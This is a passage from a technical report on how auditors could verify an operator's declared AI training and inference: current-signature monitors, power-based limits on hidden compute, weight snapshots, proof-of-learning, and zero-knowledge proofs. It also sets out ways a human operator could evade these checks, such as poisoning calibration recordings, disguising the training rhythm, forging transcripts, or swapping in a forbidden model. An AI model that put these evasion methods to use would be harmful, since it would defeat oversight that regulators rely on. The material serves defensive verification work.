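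He then added idling to the recordings that set the threshold, but still trained the detector only on text generation. Idling still got high scores, and because the threshold has to be above nearly all the scores in its set, it rose from 0.569 to 0.786. That was above the scores of hidden training, so the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no alarms on declared work, so the auditor would have had no sign of a problem.

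The auditor can expose this failure by having the chip run a known training workload. The properly prepared monitor flagged every window of such a sample, while the blinded one flagged 0.17 per cent of them.

Passing this test doesn't prove that the monitor works, because the operator might secretly train a model while the auditor is making the reference recordings. The threshold is the score that 5 per cent of those recordings exceed, so training needs to make up only about 5 per cent of them to raise the threshold into the range of training's own scores. In Kimpson's data, adding 18 windows of training to 340 windows of declared work was enough to hide the run in which training and inference shared the chip. The monitor still flagged more than 99 per cent of ordinary training, so testing it with a sample of ordinary training would not have revealed the problem. The auditor's sample should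 therefore resemble the hidden work that most worries the auditor.

Kimpson mainly recommends that the auditor witness the recording and ensure that the operator can't train during it. The operator therefore has to grant closer access for a while in exchange for less intrusive monitoring later. A single visit may not be enough. References that Kimpson built from about four minutes of text generation flagged 29 per cent of the text generation recorded on other days, compared with 11 per cent of the rest of the same run. He recommends recording over several sessions. The operator would presumably also need a new recording whenever it changed its model or serving software.

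### How much computing a power reading can rule out

Every operation uses energy, but the amount varies, so an auditor can't work out how many operations a chip performed by dividing its total energy use by a fixed energy per operation. Kimpson and colleagues explain this problem in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* and calculate how much uncertainty it leaves.

A chip uses energy when its circuits switch. The energy an operation needs depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, how far the data travel inside the machine, and the supply voltage. On an Nvidia A100, the generation before the H100, Kimpson and colleagues measured between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Most of this 25-fold range came from the number format, but even 16-bit operations varied by a factor of two, from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. The same meter reading can therefore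 come from fewer operations that each use more energy or from more operations that each use less.

They define β (beta) as the largest amount of hidden computation that an auditor can't rule out from the power trace, as a share of what the chip could do in the same period at its peak rate in the declared number format. At a β of 0.2, a fifth of the chip's declared capacity could be doing hidden work without pushing energy use above the total that the auditor has to accept.

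Two limits determine β. The first comes from energy. The auditor has confirmed by other means that the declared work took place, but knows its energy cost only within a range. It has to accept any total that honest work could have produced, so hidden work can use whatever energy the declared work leaves below that maximum:

energy limit = (*h* × (*r*_high − *r*_low) + *s*) ÷ *r*_hidden

Here *h* is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, *r*_high and *r*_low are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, and *r*_hidden is the lowest energy per hidden operation. The term *s* is the uncertainty in the energy the chip uses for everything else, such as power drawn while idle, divided by the number of operations at full capacity.

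The second limit is that hidden work must also fit on the chip:

capacity limit = (1 − *h*) × *γ*

The factor *γ* (gamma) is the peak rate in the hidden work's number format divided by the peak rate in the declared format. β is the smaller of the two limits.

Suppose a chip could do 100 operations in some period, and its operator declares 50. Each declared operation uses between 1.0 and 1.4 units of energy, so the auditor has to accept a total of up to 70 units. If the declared work used only 50 units, the remaining 20 could power 20 hidden operations at the minimum of 1.0 unit each. With no other slack, the energy limit is 0.5 × (1.4 − 1.0) ÷ 1.0 = 0.2. If the hidden work uses the same number format, the capacity limit is 0.5, so β is the smaller of the two, 0.2.

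As declared work increases, uncertainty about its energy use grows, but the chip has less spare capacity for hidden work. In this example, β peaks at 0.29 when declared work uses 71 per cent of capacity and falls to zero when it uses all of it. If the β of 0.2 applied to the hypothetical operator's whole site, the auditor couldn't rule out 3.1×10²⁵ hidden FLOP in a quarter, nearly as much as the declared training run used.

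Kimpson and colleagues' results for the A100 depend heavily on what else the auditor knows or is willing to assume:

| What the auditor knows or assumes, adding one condition per row | Upper limit on β |
|---|---|
| The total energy and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much as those in two measured pieces of a language model | 0.071 |
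| The chip was busy, with its data loaded, throughout | 0.059 |

The worst case can exceed 1 because 8-bit operations run twice as fast as 16-bit ones on this chip, and β measures capacity in the declared 16-bit format. With the measured values, the energy limit is about 2.14*h* + 0.26 and the capacity limit is 2(1 − *h*). The two limits are equal, at 1.16, when the declared work uses 42 per cent of capacity.

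The 1.16 figure is based on every uncertain quantity taking the value that most helps the operator at the same time, which may not be possible on a real chip. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also ran a test on an A100, and hid work equal to at least 0.41 of its capacity while keeping the energy total within what the auditor would accept. The hidden work was a calculation made for the test, not a real training run, but 0.41 is still a lot, because a chip at 40 per cent utilisation does only about that much work in total.

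Auditors can't yet meet the strictest conditions. Lowering β from 1.16 to 0.34 requires knowing the chip's clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of checking it independently is ready for use. Without the clock speed, re-running the declared work leaves β at about 1. They also had to assume that the auditor's chips and the operator's differ only slightly in energy use. Lowering β further, to 0.071, requires an assumption about work that the auditor can't see. Even a β of 0.059 would leave 9.2×10²⁴ FLOP unexplained in a quarter at the hypothetical site, just below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

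The energy figures come from the A100's own counter, which is reasonable in a laboratory where nobody has a reason to falsify the readings. An outside meter would also include power supply losses and cooling energy, so it would probably leave more uncertainty.

### Why both results can be true

A coil can detect every hidden episode of training, while a power meter can place only a weak upper limit on the amount of hidden computing, because the two methods use different information. The signature check uses the pattern of the current and ignores its size, and the coil can't register a steady current at all. β depends only on the total energy, not on when the chip used it. Similarly, a second-by-second record of a household's electricity use may show when the washing machine was spinning, but the annual bill won't show how often the household did its laundry.

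β covers everything the operator might do within the measured ranges of energy use, whereas Kimpson's detection rates cover only the disguises he tried, none of which he adapted to his detector. Neither study tested whether the computation that passed the energy test would also pass the signature check.

With the signature check, compute accounting could avoid estimating FLOP from energy. Baker and colleagues suggest counting the chip-hours in which the physical signature matches the declared job. The operator's 7,000 serving chips provide 15.1 million chip-hours in 90 days. Compute accounting alone could miss a hidden run of 1.1×10²⁵ FLOP on half of these chips. If a reliable signature check matched 99 per cent of the chip-hours to declared serving, the remaining 151,000 chip-hours could provide only about 2×10²³ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation.

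This calculation assumes that nobody can disguise training as the declared service. Kimpson's experiments support that assumption but don't prove it. The closest hidden run scored 0.658, not far above the alarm threshold of 0.629. A matching signature also doesn't show that the job produced the outputs the operator reported, so the auditor would still have to re-run a sample of the work.

### From one chip to a whole building

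To copy Kimpson's set-up, the auditor of the hypothetical site would need 20,000 coils and equipment to record and analyse their signals. One sensor for each rack of servers would be cheaper but less precise, and Kimpson didn't test one coil on several chips. His model had 168 million parameters, and the operator's has more than 2,000 times as many. The coil also missed any current that reached the chip through its slot in the server instead of the supply cable.

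A single meter for the whole building would be cheaper still. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines what such a meter could detect. The meter might take ten readings a second, a million times fewer than Gargiulo and Kulp's sensor, and it would measure the combined power draw of many jobs. But it can detect the moments when chips in a large training run pause together, which don't occur in one-chip tests. In this study, the pauses come about once a second and make the building's power draw rise and fall.

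This rhythm drifts, for example when a chip overheats and the others have to wait for it, so a test for one fixed frequency soon loses track of it. Kimpson and colleagues used a method from sonar that follows a drifting tone. The method divides the record into short overlapping frames, measures which frequencies are strong in each, and finds the slowly changing frequency that stands out most over the whole record. Inference produced no lasting tone in their model.

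In tests on simulated data, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of readings when the operator wasn't trying to hide them, with false alarms in 1 per cent of the five-minute periods without a large run. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent.

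A 1 per cent error rate still means about three false alarms a day at every site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from a whole day, which reduced false alarms to roughly one in a thousand days of honest operation. They also tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The most effective disguise, a variant of one of the eight, hid training in 73 per cent of the five-minute periods, but the combined test still caught 87 per cent of such runs within a day. In experiments with a very small model, this disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to reach the same quality.

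These results are promising for an ordinary, inexpensive meter, but Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real multi-chip facility. They based their simulation of training on published measurements, but they haven't checked their own model of inference against real traces, so the false-alarm rates are less certain than the other results. Some permitted work also has a steady rhythm, such as large batches of prompts that many servers process in step.

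Equipment that smooths power for the grid could also remove the rhythm of training before it reaches the meter. The auditor would then have to put a meter between this equipment and the chips, or on the equipment itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training.

Most of these tests are designed to detect training hidden among inference. At the hypothetical site, 12,000 chips are openly training a model, so a meter for the whole building would detect training whether or not the operator was hiding a second run. The auditor could put the 7,000 serving chips on a separate meter. The auditor could also compare readings from meters inside the site with the power supplied from outside. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) suggests combining these inside and outside measurements, in addition to searching the grid for undeclared sites.

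If the power draw of the 12,000 training chips showed two rhythms, the auditor would want to know how large the second run was, which would again mean estimating computation from energy. Kimpson and colleagues have so far calculated β only for a single chip, not for a whole data centre, where the operator can choose how to divide the work among thousands of chips.

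## Can an auditor confirm that a declared training run happened as described?

Power and current readings may show that 12,000 chips ran a training job for 87 days, but not that the job produced the declared 400-billion-parameter model or used the 15 trillion tokens on the operator's list. The best evidence for those claims is in the model's weights, because each update to them depends on the starting values, the data used so far and their order, and the training settings.

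Shavit built his 2023 monitoring design on this. Chips save small samples of the weights while they train, the developer keeps a full account of the run, and the auditor checks that the two agree. It works in five steps:

1. During training, the operator writes a "training transcript". It contains the settings, the data in the order the model saw them, and full copies of the weights at intervals, called checkpoints. The auditor gets only hashes of the transcript. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes completely if the file changes at all.
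2. At random moments, the chip's firmware briefly halts the work and copies the weights in the chip's memory. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip holds only a piece, called a shard. The firmware stores a hash of the shard where the operator can't alter it, and the operator keeps the shard itself.
3. Inspectors draw chips at random from a list of all the chips the operator owns. They check each chip's serial number, read its stored hashes and look for tampering.
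4. For each hash, the operator produces the matching shard and the transcript of the run it came from, on computers that both sides trust. The auditor repeats parts of the training to see whether the transcript leads to that shard.
5. The auditor checks the transcript against the rules, for example by adding up the FLOP, searching the data or testing the finished model.

Taking snapshots at random times prevents the operator from swapping in harmless weights just before one. A shard is a good fingerprint because it contains millions of numbers. Even if the auditor rounded each number to a single bit, there would be far more than 2^1,000,000 possible shards, so a different run won't produce the same one by accident. An operator with something to hide would have to forge a transcript that appears to produce the recorded shard.

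The scheme also burdens honest operators, who have to keep a transcript of every run whose snapshots an inspector might find. This includes small experiments, because a shard from one looks just like a shard from a frontier run.

### How many chips to inspect

A single incriminating snapshot is enough, so inspectors need only a sample of the chips. The formula for random checks of records also applies to chips. If a share *f* of them took part in a violation, inspectors who check *n* chips will find at least one of those with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. If 1 per cent took part, inspectors must check 299 chips for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. At the hypothetical site, 1 per cent is 200 chips, which at 40 per cent utilisation could perform about 6.2×10²³ FLOP in a quarter, roughly twice the compute used to train GPT-3.

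The number of inspections an auditor needs depends only on the share of chips that did forbidden work. A violation involving the same number of chips therefore takes more inspections to detect in a larger fleet, because those chips are a smaller share of it. If 200 chips did the forbidden work at a site with 1.5 million, the auditor would need about 22,500 inspections.

A chip that took part in the run but never saved a snapshot holds no evidence of it. If chips save *r* snapshots a day on average, at random times, the chance that a chip saves at least one in *T* days is 1 − e^(−*rT*), and the auditor should multiply *f* by this number. At Shavit's assumed rate of one snapshot every ten days, 95 per cent of the chips involved in a 30-day run would hold evidence, and the auditor would need 314 inspections instead of 299. For a 10-day run, only 63 per cent would, and the auditor would need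 473.

Shavit calculates that using fewer chips for longer improves an operator's chances of escaping detection by less than 5 per cent, because the inspectors keep coming back and have more opportunities to sample each chip. A snapshot from early in a run isn't incriminating, since the operator could have stopped before the run crossed the legal threshold. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs that reach twice the threshold. An auditor who finds this too lax can look for runs half as large.

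These numbers hold only if the logs haven't been falsified and the list of chips is complete, because inspectors can't sample an unlisted chip. Shavit accepts that a capable operator with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, but expects the attack to leave damage that an inspector would notice. The larger gap may be in what the chips log, because Shavit knew of no simple way for firmware to distinguish training from other work that AI chips do. Until there is one, he would exempt some chips from logging, and the guarantee would cover only the rest. Many of the hundreds of thousands of chips sold before 2023 also lack the security features that the design needs.

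### Re-running part of the work

The auditor would need 12,000 chips of its own for 87 days to repeat the whole declared run. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed checking only some of the transitions between saved checkpoints. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues developed a full protocol, intended mainly to settle who owns a model and to check work done by untrusted computers. Shavit's fourth step borrows from that protocol.

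In proof-of-learning, the developer saves the weights every *k* updates and records which data each update used. The auditor first tests whether the initial weights look like random draws from the declared distribution. Without this test, a thief could take a finished model, train it for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were a lucky random initialization. If training started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof.

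The auditor then loads one checkpoint, performs the next *k* updates with the recorded data, and measures how far the result is from the next checkpoint. If the distance is below a tolerance, δ (delta), the segment passes.

If the hypothetical operator used 16 million tokens per update, the run had about 940,000 updates. Saving a checkpoint every 1,000 updates would produce 940 checkpoints. At two bytes per weight, each checkpoint takes 800 GB, and all of them together take about 750 TB. The auditor also needs the optimiser's state, the running averages that many training methods keep for each weight, so the total would be a few times higher. That is a lot of storage, but not an unusual amount for a site of this size. Re-running 1 per cent of the segments would require 3.6×10²³ FLOP, which would take 1,000 H100s ten days at 40 per cent utilisation.

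### Why two honest runs differ

Even when a training run is described accurately, repeating it rarely gives exactly the same weights, because computers round their results and the order in which they add numbers affects the rounding. For example, a machine that keeps three digits rounds 100.4 to 100, so adding 0.4 to 100 twice still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A GPU splits long sums among many circuits and may combine the parts in a different order each time. Each update to the weights builds on the last, so small differences grow.

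The tolerance, δ, must be larger than the error of an honest re-run but much smaller than the distance between the results of two separate training runs (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*). The right value depends on the chips, the model, the data and the length of the segment, so the auditor has to calibrate it beforehand.

Developers can instead force the chips to add in a fixed order, which removes the need for a tolerance. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that this slows training by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. Fixing the order is harder for larger models because developers often split single matrix multiplications across several chips, and the existing settings that make this step repeatable cut communication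 speed by 64 to 89 per cent. The paper proposes custom software to avoid most of that loss.

When results are exactly repeatable, two parties can settle a dispute by comparing hashes. *Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism* (Srivastava and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme in which an auditor who doubts a model trains it again, and both sides store their weights in a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes of hashes whose single top hash, the root, changes if any of the contents change. The two sides then find the first update on which they disagree by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 comparisons for 940,000 updates. The search takes little compute, but the auditor has to repeat the training first, which rules the method out for a frontier run.

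### Forged transcripts

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a proof would take at least as much work as training the model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) showed in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* that it could take less, and Fang and colleagues later showed the same. Fang's team included all seven people who had proposed the original protocol.

The original audit was vulnerable partly because a forger could predict which segments of training would be checked. To save computation, the auditor re-ran only the segments that changed the model most in each pass through the data, expecting a forger's shortcuts to show up there. A forger who knows this can do those segments honestly and fake others. The auditor also accepts any segment that ends close enough to the declared result, and a forger can choose data that steer a false segment within that tolerance.

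Shavit's auditor faces a harder problem than the one Jia and colleagues considered. A thief forges a proof to avoid paying for training, so has no reason to produce a forgery that costs more than the training itself. A government hiding a forbidden run may be willing to pay twice the cost of training, and it can use the true transcript to construct its forgery. Shavit left the design of a secure protocol for this case as an open problem.

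The main improvement since then has been to choose which segments of training to check only after the developer has committed to its checkpoints. In *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking the training behind scientific results, the developer hashes its checkpoints into a Merkle tree after each pass through the data and publishes the root. A public source of randomness, such as the next block of a blockchain, then determines which segments the verifier will re-run, so the developer can't know in advance which ones it must train honestly. The developer can also delete the checkpoints that weren't drawn, which greatly reduces storage.

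Shavit suggests an even earlier commitment, in which the operator fixes the settings and the order of the data before training starts. The operator then can't design them to lead to a particular snapshot, because the snapshot doesn't exist yet. This works for ordinary training on a fixed body of text. It is less clear how it would work for reinforcement learning, where the model writes much of its own training data. Shavit would also have auditors keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that a forger doesn't know every check it has to pass.

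*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) went further and described a system that records every update. The system multiplies the weights by a fixed set of random directions to get a much smaller table of numbers, then hashes that table to make a fingerprint. Each update's record contains the fingerprints from before and after the update and a hash of the data. The fingerprint after one update must match the one before the next, so an operator can't insert an extra update between them. The system also replays a random 1 per cent of updates to check that the declared data and code produce the recorded change.

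Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Training the largest model, which they split across two GPUs, took at most 1.19 times as long as it did without the system and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. At the hypothetical site, a 19 per cent slowdown would extend training from 87 days to 104. Liu and Sharma also tried to change a finished model's behaviour without changing its fingerprint, and the system detected every version that they plotted.

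Such a system is weaker at detecting falsification confined to a few updates. Under the sampling formula, an auditor who replays 1 per cent of updates has a 95 per cent chance of catching an operator that falsifies 299 updates, but only about a 10 per cent chance if the operator falsifies ten. At 16 million tokens each, ten updates contain 160 million tokens. Liu and Sharma detected nearly all data changes large enough to matter in known poisoning attacks, but they spread the changes evenly over the run, and an operator could lower its chance of detection by concentrating them in a few updates.

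The replay also runs on the developer's machines, controlled by a program that Liu and Sharma disguised to make it hard to alter. They call its security an engineering assumption. That may be good enough for their public leaderboard of research results, but not for an audit of a state with professional hackers. Whoever audits such a state would want to run the replays themselves.

### Which data went in

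Many rules concern the training data more than the computing. A regulator may want to know whether a developer left out data on dangerous biology, or whether it used the safety examples it claimed to use. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "proof-of-training-data" for a protocol that lets a developer convince an auditor which data produced a model.

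One method needs no re-training. A language model overfits to the text it was just trained on, so it predicts that text better than similar text, though the effect fades as training continues. If the operator says that the model was trained on certain documents between two checkpoints, the auditor can test whether the later checkpoint predicts them unusually well. The auditor only has to run the model on the documents, which takes far less computation than training on them.

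This is good at exposing data that the operator declared but didn't use, since a model that never read the safety examples will show no such bump. Undeclared data are much harder to find. If the operator secretly mixed in virus sequences, the declared documents would still produce the expected bumps, and the auditor wouldn't know what other text to test. In Liu and Sharma's tests, the statistical method could not reliably detect added data. An auditor with its own list of forbidden texts could test for those, but not for anything missing from the list.

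Re-execution is stronger here because an auditor who repeats a training segment with only the declared text will get different weights if the operator secretly trained on extra text. The auditor can detect this only if the difference exceeds the tolerance allowed for rounding error, so a little extra text can go undetected unless the training is exactly repeatable.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

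Every form of re-execution requires someone to load the operator's weights and data into a computer and run them. A zero-knowledge proof of training avoids this. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a way to prove that a model was "trained correctly on a committed dataset" while revealing nothing else about the model or the data.

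The operator first publishes cryptographic commitments to the weights and data, which are short codes that fix the contents without disclosing them. It then writes the training calculation as a set of equations and proves that the committed numbers satisfy them. For matrix multiplication, most systems use a protocol called sumcheck. The operator claims that a long sum has a certain value, and the auditor replies with a random number that combines the terms in pairs, which leaves a claim about a sum half as long. After 30 rounds, a sum of a billion terms is reduced to one value, which the auditor checks against the commitment. If the operator's original claim was false, it will almost certainly fail this check. For functions such as exponentials, the operator proves that each input and output appear together in a public table of correct pairs.

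*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this to LoRA fine-tuning, which freezes a model's weights and trains small added matrices. Its proof covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the update, while keeping secret the original weights, the added matrices, the training examples and all intermediate values. The auditor generally learns the model's architecture, because the equations in the proof depend on it.

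Proofs of full training are still limited to small networks. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that training is much harder to prove than inference because it is long, often random, and carries its state from one step to the next. Kaizen, a system from 2024, handles long training runs by combining the proofs of many updates. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen needs about 15 minutes per update for VGG-11, an older image classifier. An earlier system, zkDL, is much faster per update but has also handled only small models.

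| System | What the operator proves | Largest model | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | One update in full training | About 10 million parameters | Under a second |
| Kaizen | One update in full training, combined with earlier ones | VGG-11 | About 15 minutes |
| zkLoRA | One fine-tuning update on one text sample | 13 billion parameters | 4 minutes, plus 9 for the commitments |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score on one 512-token text | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the parts tested |

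An auditor can check a zkLoRA proof in less than four seconds and a zkLLMPoT proof in less than half a second. But the operator takes about a thousand times as long to generate a zkLoRA proof as to run the fine-tuning step itself, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026). At that ratio, proving the whole declared run would occupy the same 12,000 chips for 238 years.

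Xia and colleagues attribute the computing overhead to a mismatch between the proofs and the chips. AI chips are fast because they multiply short, imprecise numbers, while many proofs need exact arithmetic on numbers about 256 bits long. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value as well as the weights. For one fine-tuning update of a 7-billion-parameter model, this takes about 2.9 TB of memory in total, and the work fits on an 80 GB chip only because the software handles one layer at a time.

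The operator could prove a random sample of updates instead. If the thousandfold ratio also held for full training, proving one update in a thousand would take about as much compute as the run itself. The auditor would get about 940 proven updates, which would give a 95 per cent chance of exposing an operator that falsified 0.3 per cent of the run. Re-executing the same sample would take a thousandth as much compute. The extra compute makes sense only if the two sides can't agree on a computer they both trust.

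Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out a less obvious drawback, which is that existing systems convert the model to exact whole-number arithmetic before proving anything. The proof is therefore about a slightly different calculation from the one the GPUs did, which matters for an audit of what the chips computed.

Their own design would prove statements about the original arithmetic. During training, the operator publishes hashes of selected intermediate results, and a device on the network independently records traffic between servers. When the auditor challenges an update, the operator repeats it on its own GPUs and proves only that a random sample of the numbers is correct. If 1 per cent of the numbers in a matrix are wrong, the probability that a random sample of 4,605 misses them all is about 10⁻²⁰, by the same formula that gave 299 chips.

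For a model with 405 billion parameters, almost exactly the size of the hypothetical one, the paper estimates that this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training, and that a deployable proof of concept would take about three years. These are estimates for a system nobody has built. The paper lists 13 unsolved problems and says that failure on one of them, proving the backward pass at a useful scale, would force a redesign. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models that use only some of their weights for each token, which rules out many current frontier models. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* seems right to make re-execution on isolated computers its tentative plan A and to keep zero-knowledge proofs as plan B in case they mature.

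Liang and colleagues reduce the computation needed by proving less. In zkLLMPoT, the operator commits to a finished model, the auditor then picks test texts, and the operator proves how well the committed model scores on them. The computation needed doesn't depend on how long training took. An auditor could use this to check a claimed capability or test whether the model has memorised a particular document. But the proof doesn't show how the operator trained the model, so it can't verify compliance with a rule about training FLOP or confirm that a list of the training data is complete. So far, Liang and colleagues have timed only the main operations, not a proof of a whole model.

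### What a faithful re-run leaves open

Even if the operator passes every test and the auditor is sure that the declared data and code produced the declared model, the auditor still knows nothing about the 1,000 chips that the operator reported as broken, or about any second job that ran on the 12,000 training chips between updates, because a transcript describes only one run. Scher and Thiergart therefore combine partial re-running with compute accounting.

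Re-running the declared code helps an auditor account for chip time, because the auditor can time the code on the same kind of chip instead of guessing its utilisation. But an operator can declare slow code and run a faster version that gives the same results within the tolerance. The re-run would then confirm the weights but overstate how long the training took, and the operator could use the leftover chip time for something else.

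*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (2026) proposes a different approach to undeclared training, based on compartmentalization, a property that inference workloads naturally have and frontier training workloads necessarily lack. If a data centre could prove that all its work had this property, it would show that no frontier training took place, without revealing what the work was. This could suit the 7,000 serving chips, but not the 12,000 that are openly training.

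An operator can also mislead an auditor while declaring everything. If the operator encodes prohibited biological sequences to look like ordinary text, the auditor will reproduce the weights exactly, because the re-run uses the same disguised data, and a search for such sequences will find nothing. Code can also hide its purpose, especially when the auditor runs only short segments of it. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to develop tests for data and code designed to fool partial re-execution.

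## Can an auditor confirm which model is being used, and for what?

Confirming how the operator trained its new model doesn't tell the auditor how the operator is using its 7,000 serving chips. The operator could serve a model that nobody has evaluated, or alter the approved one, for example by fine-tuning it to stop refusing dangerous requests. It could also run the approved model unaltered for a forbidden purpose, such as a covert propaganda campaign. Checks on training would not detect any of these, and much frontier computing is now inference.

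Models also change by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites tests of companies that serve Kimi K2, an open-weight Chinese model. Some companies' versions were only 61 to 72 per cent similar to the reference in how they used software tools. A bug at Anthropic made the company's model insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, yet went unnoticed for weeks.

Confirming which model is being used is easier than confirming what it is used for. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a workshop about verifying AI development, says it is tractable now to prove which version of a model is running. An auditor could use such a proof to check that customers get the version that evaluators tested.

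### Re-running a sample of answers

The basic method resembles the re-execution of training:

1. The operator commits to the approved model's weights, and evaluators test that copy.
2. For each request, the operator commits to the prompt, the answer, the settings and the name of the model.
3. Only then does the auditor pick requests at random.
4. A computer that both sides accept runs the committed model on each chosen prompt and compares the result with the recorded answer.

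The re-run takes less computing time than the original. A model normally writes one token at a time, but the auditor already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens together. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the re-run often processes three to five times as many tokens per second.

Suppose the operator's older model has 200 billion parameters and a typical request, including the answer, has 1,000 tokens. If the operator swaps the model in 1 per cent of requests, the auditor again needs a random sample of 299 requests for a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one swap. Re-running them takes about 1.2×10¹⁷ FLOP, or 40 seconds on eight H100s at 40 per cent utilisation.

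An auditor can only sample requests that the operator recorded. The operator could run undeclared requests alongside the declared ones, or send a customer one answer and record a different one generated by the approved model. Re-running the recorded requests would not reveal either practice, so the auditor also needs a separate record of what left the servers, for example from a network tap.

### Why honest answers don't repeat

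Rounding errors affect inference as well as training. A chip usually processes many customers' requests together, and how many it processes at once can change the order in which it adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the model Qwen3-235B gave 80 different answers when run 1,000 times on the same prompt, even though it always chose the highest-scoring token.

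An operator and an auditor can run the same model and get different text. If the operator's chip scores "river" at 5.09 and "stream" at 5.10, while the auditor's scores them at 5.10 and 5.08, the operator's chip outputs "stream" and the auditor's outputs "river". The two texts may have nothing in common after that word.

Engineers can write the chip's programs so that the number of requests no longer affects the result. Early versions reduced output by about 20 per cent, though newer ones seem to reduce it much less. An auditor using the same model, software and type of chip as the operator can then require an exact match. But operators often use several types of chip and their own software, so Karvonen and colleagues expect auditors will still need tests that allow some mismatch.

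### Comparing within a tolerance

With the Token-DiFR method, the auditor feeds the operator's answer into its own copy of the model and checks, at each position, which token the copy would have chosen next given the operator's text up to that point. A single different choice therefore doesn't make the texts diverge and invalidate the rest of the comparison.

Chatbots usually add some randomness when they choose a token. In the common method that Karvonen and colleagues studied, the software adds a random number to each candidate's score and picks the highest total. If the auditor knows the seed, the starting value from which the software generates these random numbers, it can add the same ones. It then calculates

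gap = total for the auditor's preferred token − total for the operator's token.

The gap is zero if the two agree, which they did for over 98 per cent of tokens. In the "river" example it is 0.02, which looks like rounding. An operator that used another model would produce more and larger gaps, so the auditor averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from known honest runs. The method caps each gap so that no single extreme one can dominate the average.

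Other methods compare the model's internal values. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the operator saves a fingerprint of the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 terabytes for a trillion tokens. TOPLOC made no errors in its own tests, but Karvonen and colleagues found that its single threshold for all models failed to detect small changes such as quantization, which stores numbers in fewer bits to save money. Their alternative, Activation-DiFR, multiplies the internal values by a random matrix to get a much shorter list, then measures the distance between the operator's list and the auditor's. It needed 25 to 75 per cent less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

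Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and generated about a million tokens in each configuration. The table shows roughly how many tokens the auditor needed to tell a changed configuration from honest ones, with a false-alarm rate of at most 1 per cent.

| Change by the operator | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stored in 4 bits instead of 16 | 100–500 | 2–4 |
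| Saved intermediate values stored in 8 bits | 1,000–5,000 | 4–20 |
| Wrong random seed | 100–500 | Can't detect it |
| Slightly more randomness than declared | A few thousand, but missed for one model on mixed hardware | Can't detect it |

These results are good for catching an operator that always uses the wrong configuration, but less helpful against one that swaps a few answers, because the auditor then has to judge each answer separately. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, a sample of 299 honest answers and one swapped answer would set off about four alarms, about three of them false. The auditor would need a stricter threshold or a second test of the flagged answers. Karvonen and colleagues also didn't test a model lightly fine-tuned to remove its refusals. Such a change could look like rounding error in ordinary conversations and matter only in dangerous ones.

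Tests of internal values also can't show that the approved model wrote the text, only that it could have processed it. An operator could write an answer with a forbidden model and then run the approved model over the finished text to get a valid fingerprint. A company that swaps models to save money would gain nothing from this, since it would still have to run the expensive model. But a state hiding a forbidden model might accept the extra computation. Token-DiFR makes this evasion much harder because it checks the choice of each token, provided that the operator had to fix the seed before seeing the prompt.

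All these methods require the auditor's computer to hold the model's weights. This is possible in an official audit with a secure machine on the operator's site, but not for an ordinary customer of a closed model. Customers with access to a trusted copy of the model can statistically compare its answers with the service's. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that one such test fails when the provider swaps 20 per cent of answers or fewer. A simpler test checks how probable the answers are under the approved model. Karvonen and colleagues defeated this test by adjusting the randomness of a quantized model until the average probability of its answers matched the approved model's.

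### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

Zero-knowledge proofs are more practical for inference than for training. The operator commits to the weights once and then proves that the committed model produced a given answer.

Such proofs have become much faster. zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports a system that takes 40 to 64 times less time per parameter and token. Anthropic released a tool called FlashProve in the same month, November 2026. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) presents FlashProve as a possible contribution to verifying limits on the pace of AI development.

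| System | Model | Proving time on one GPU | Keeps the weights secret? |
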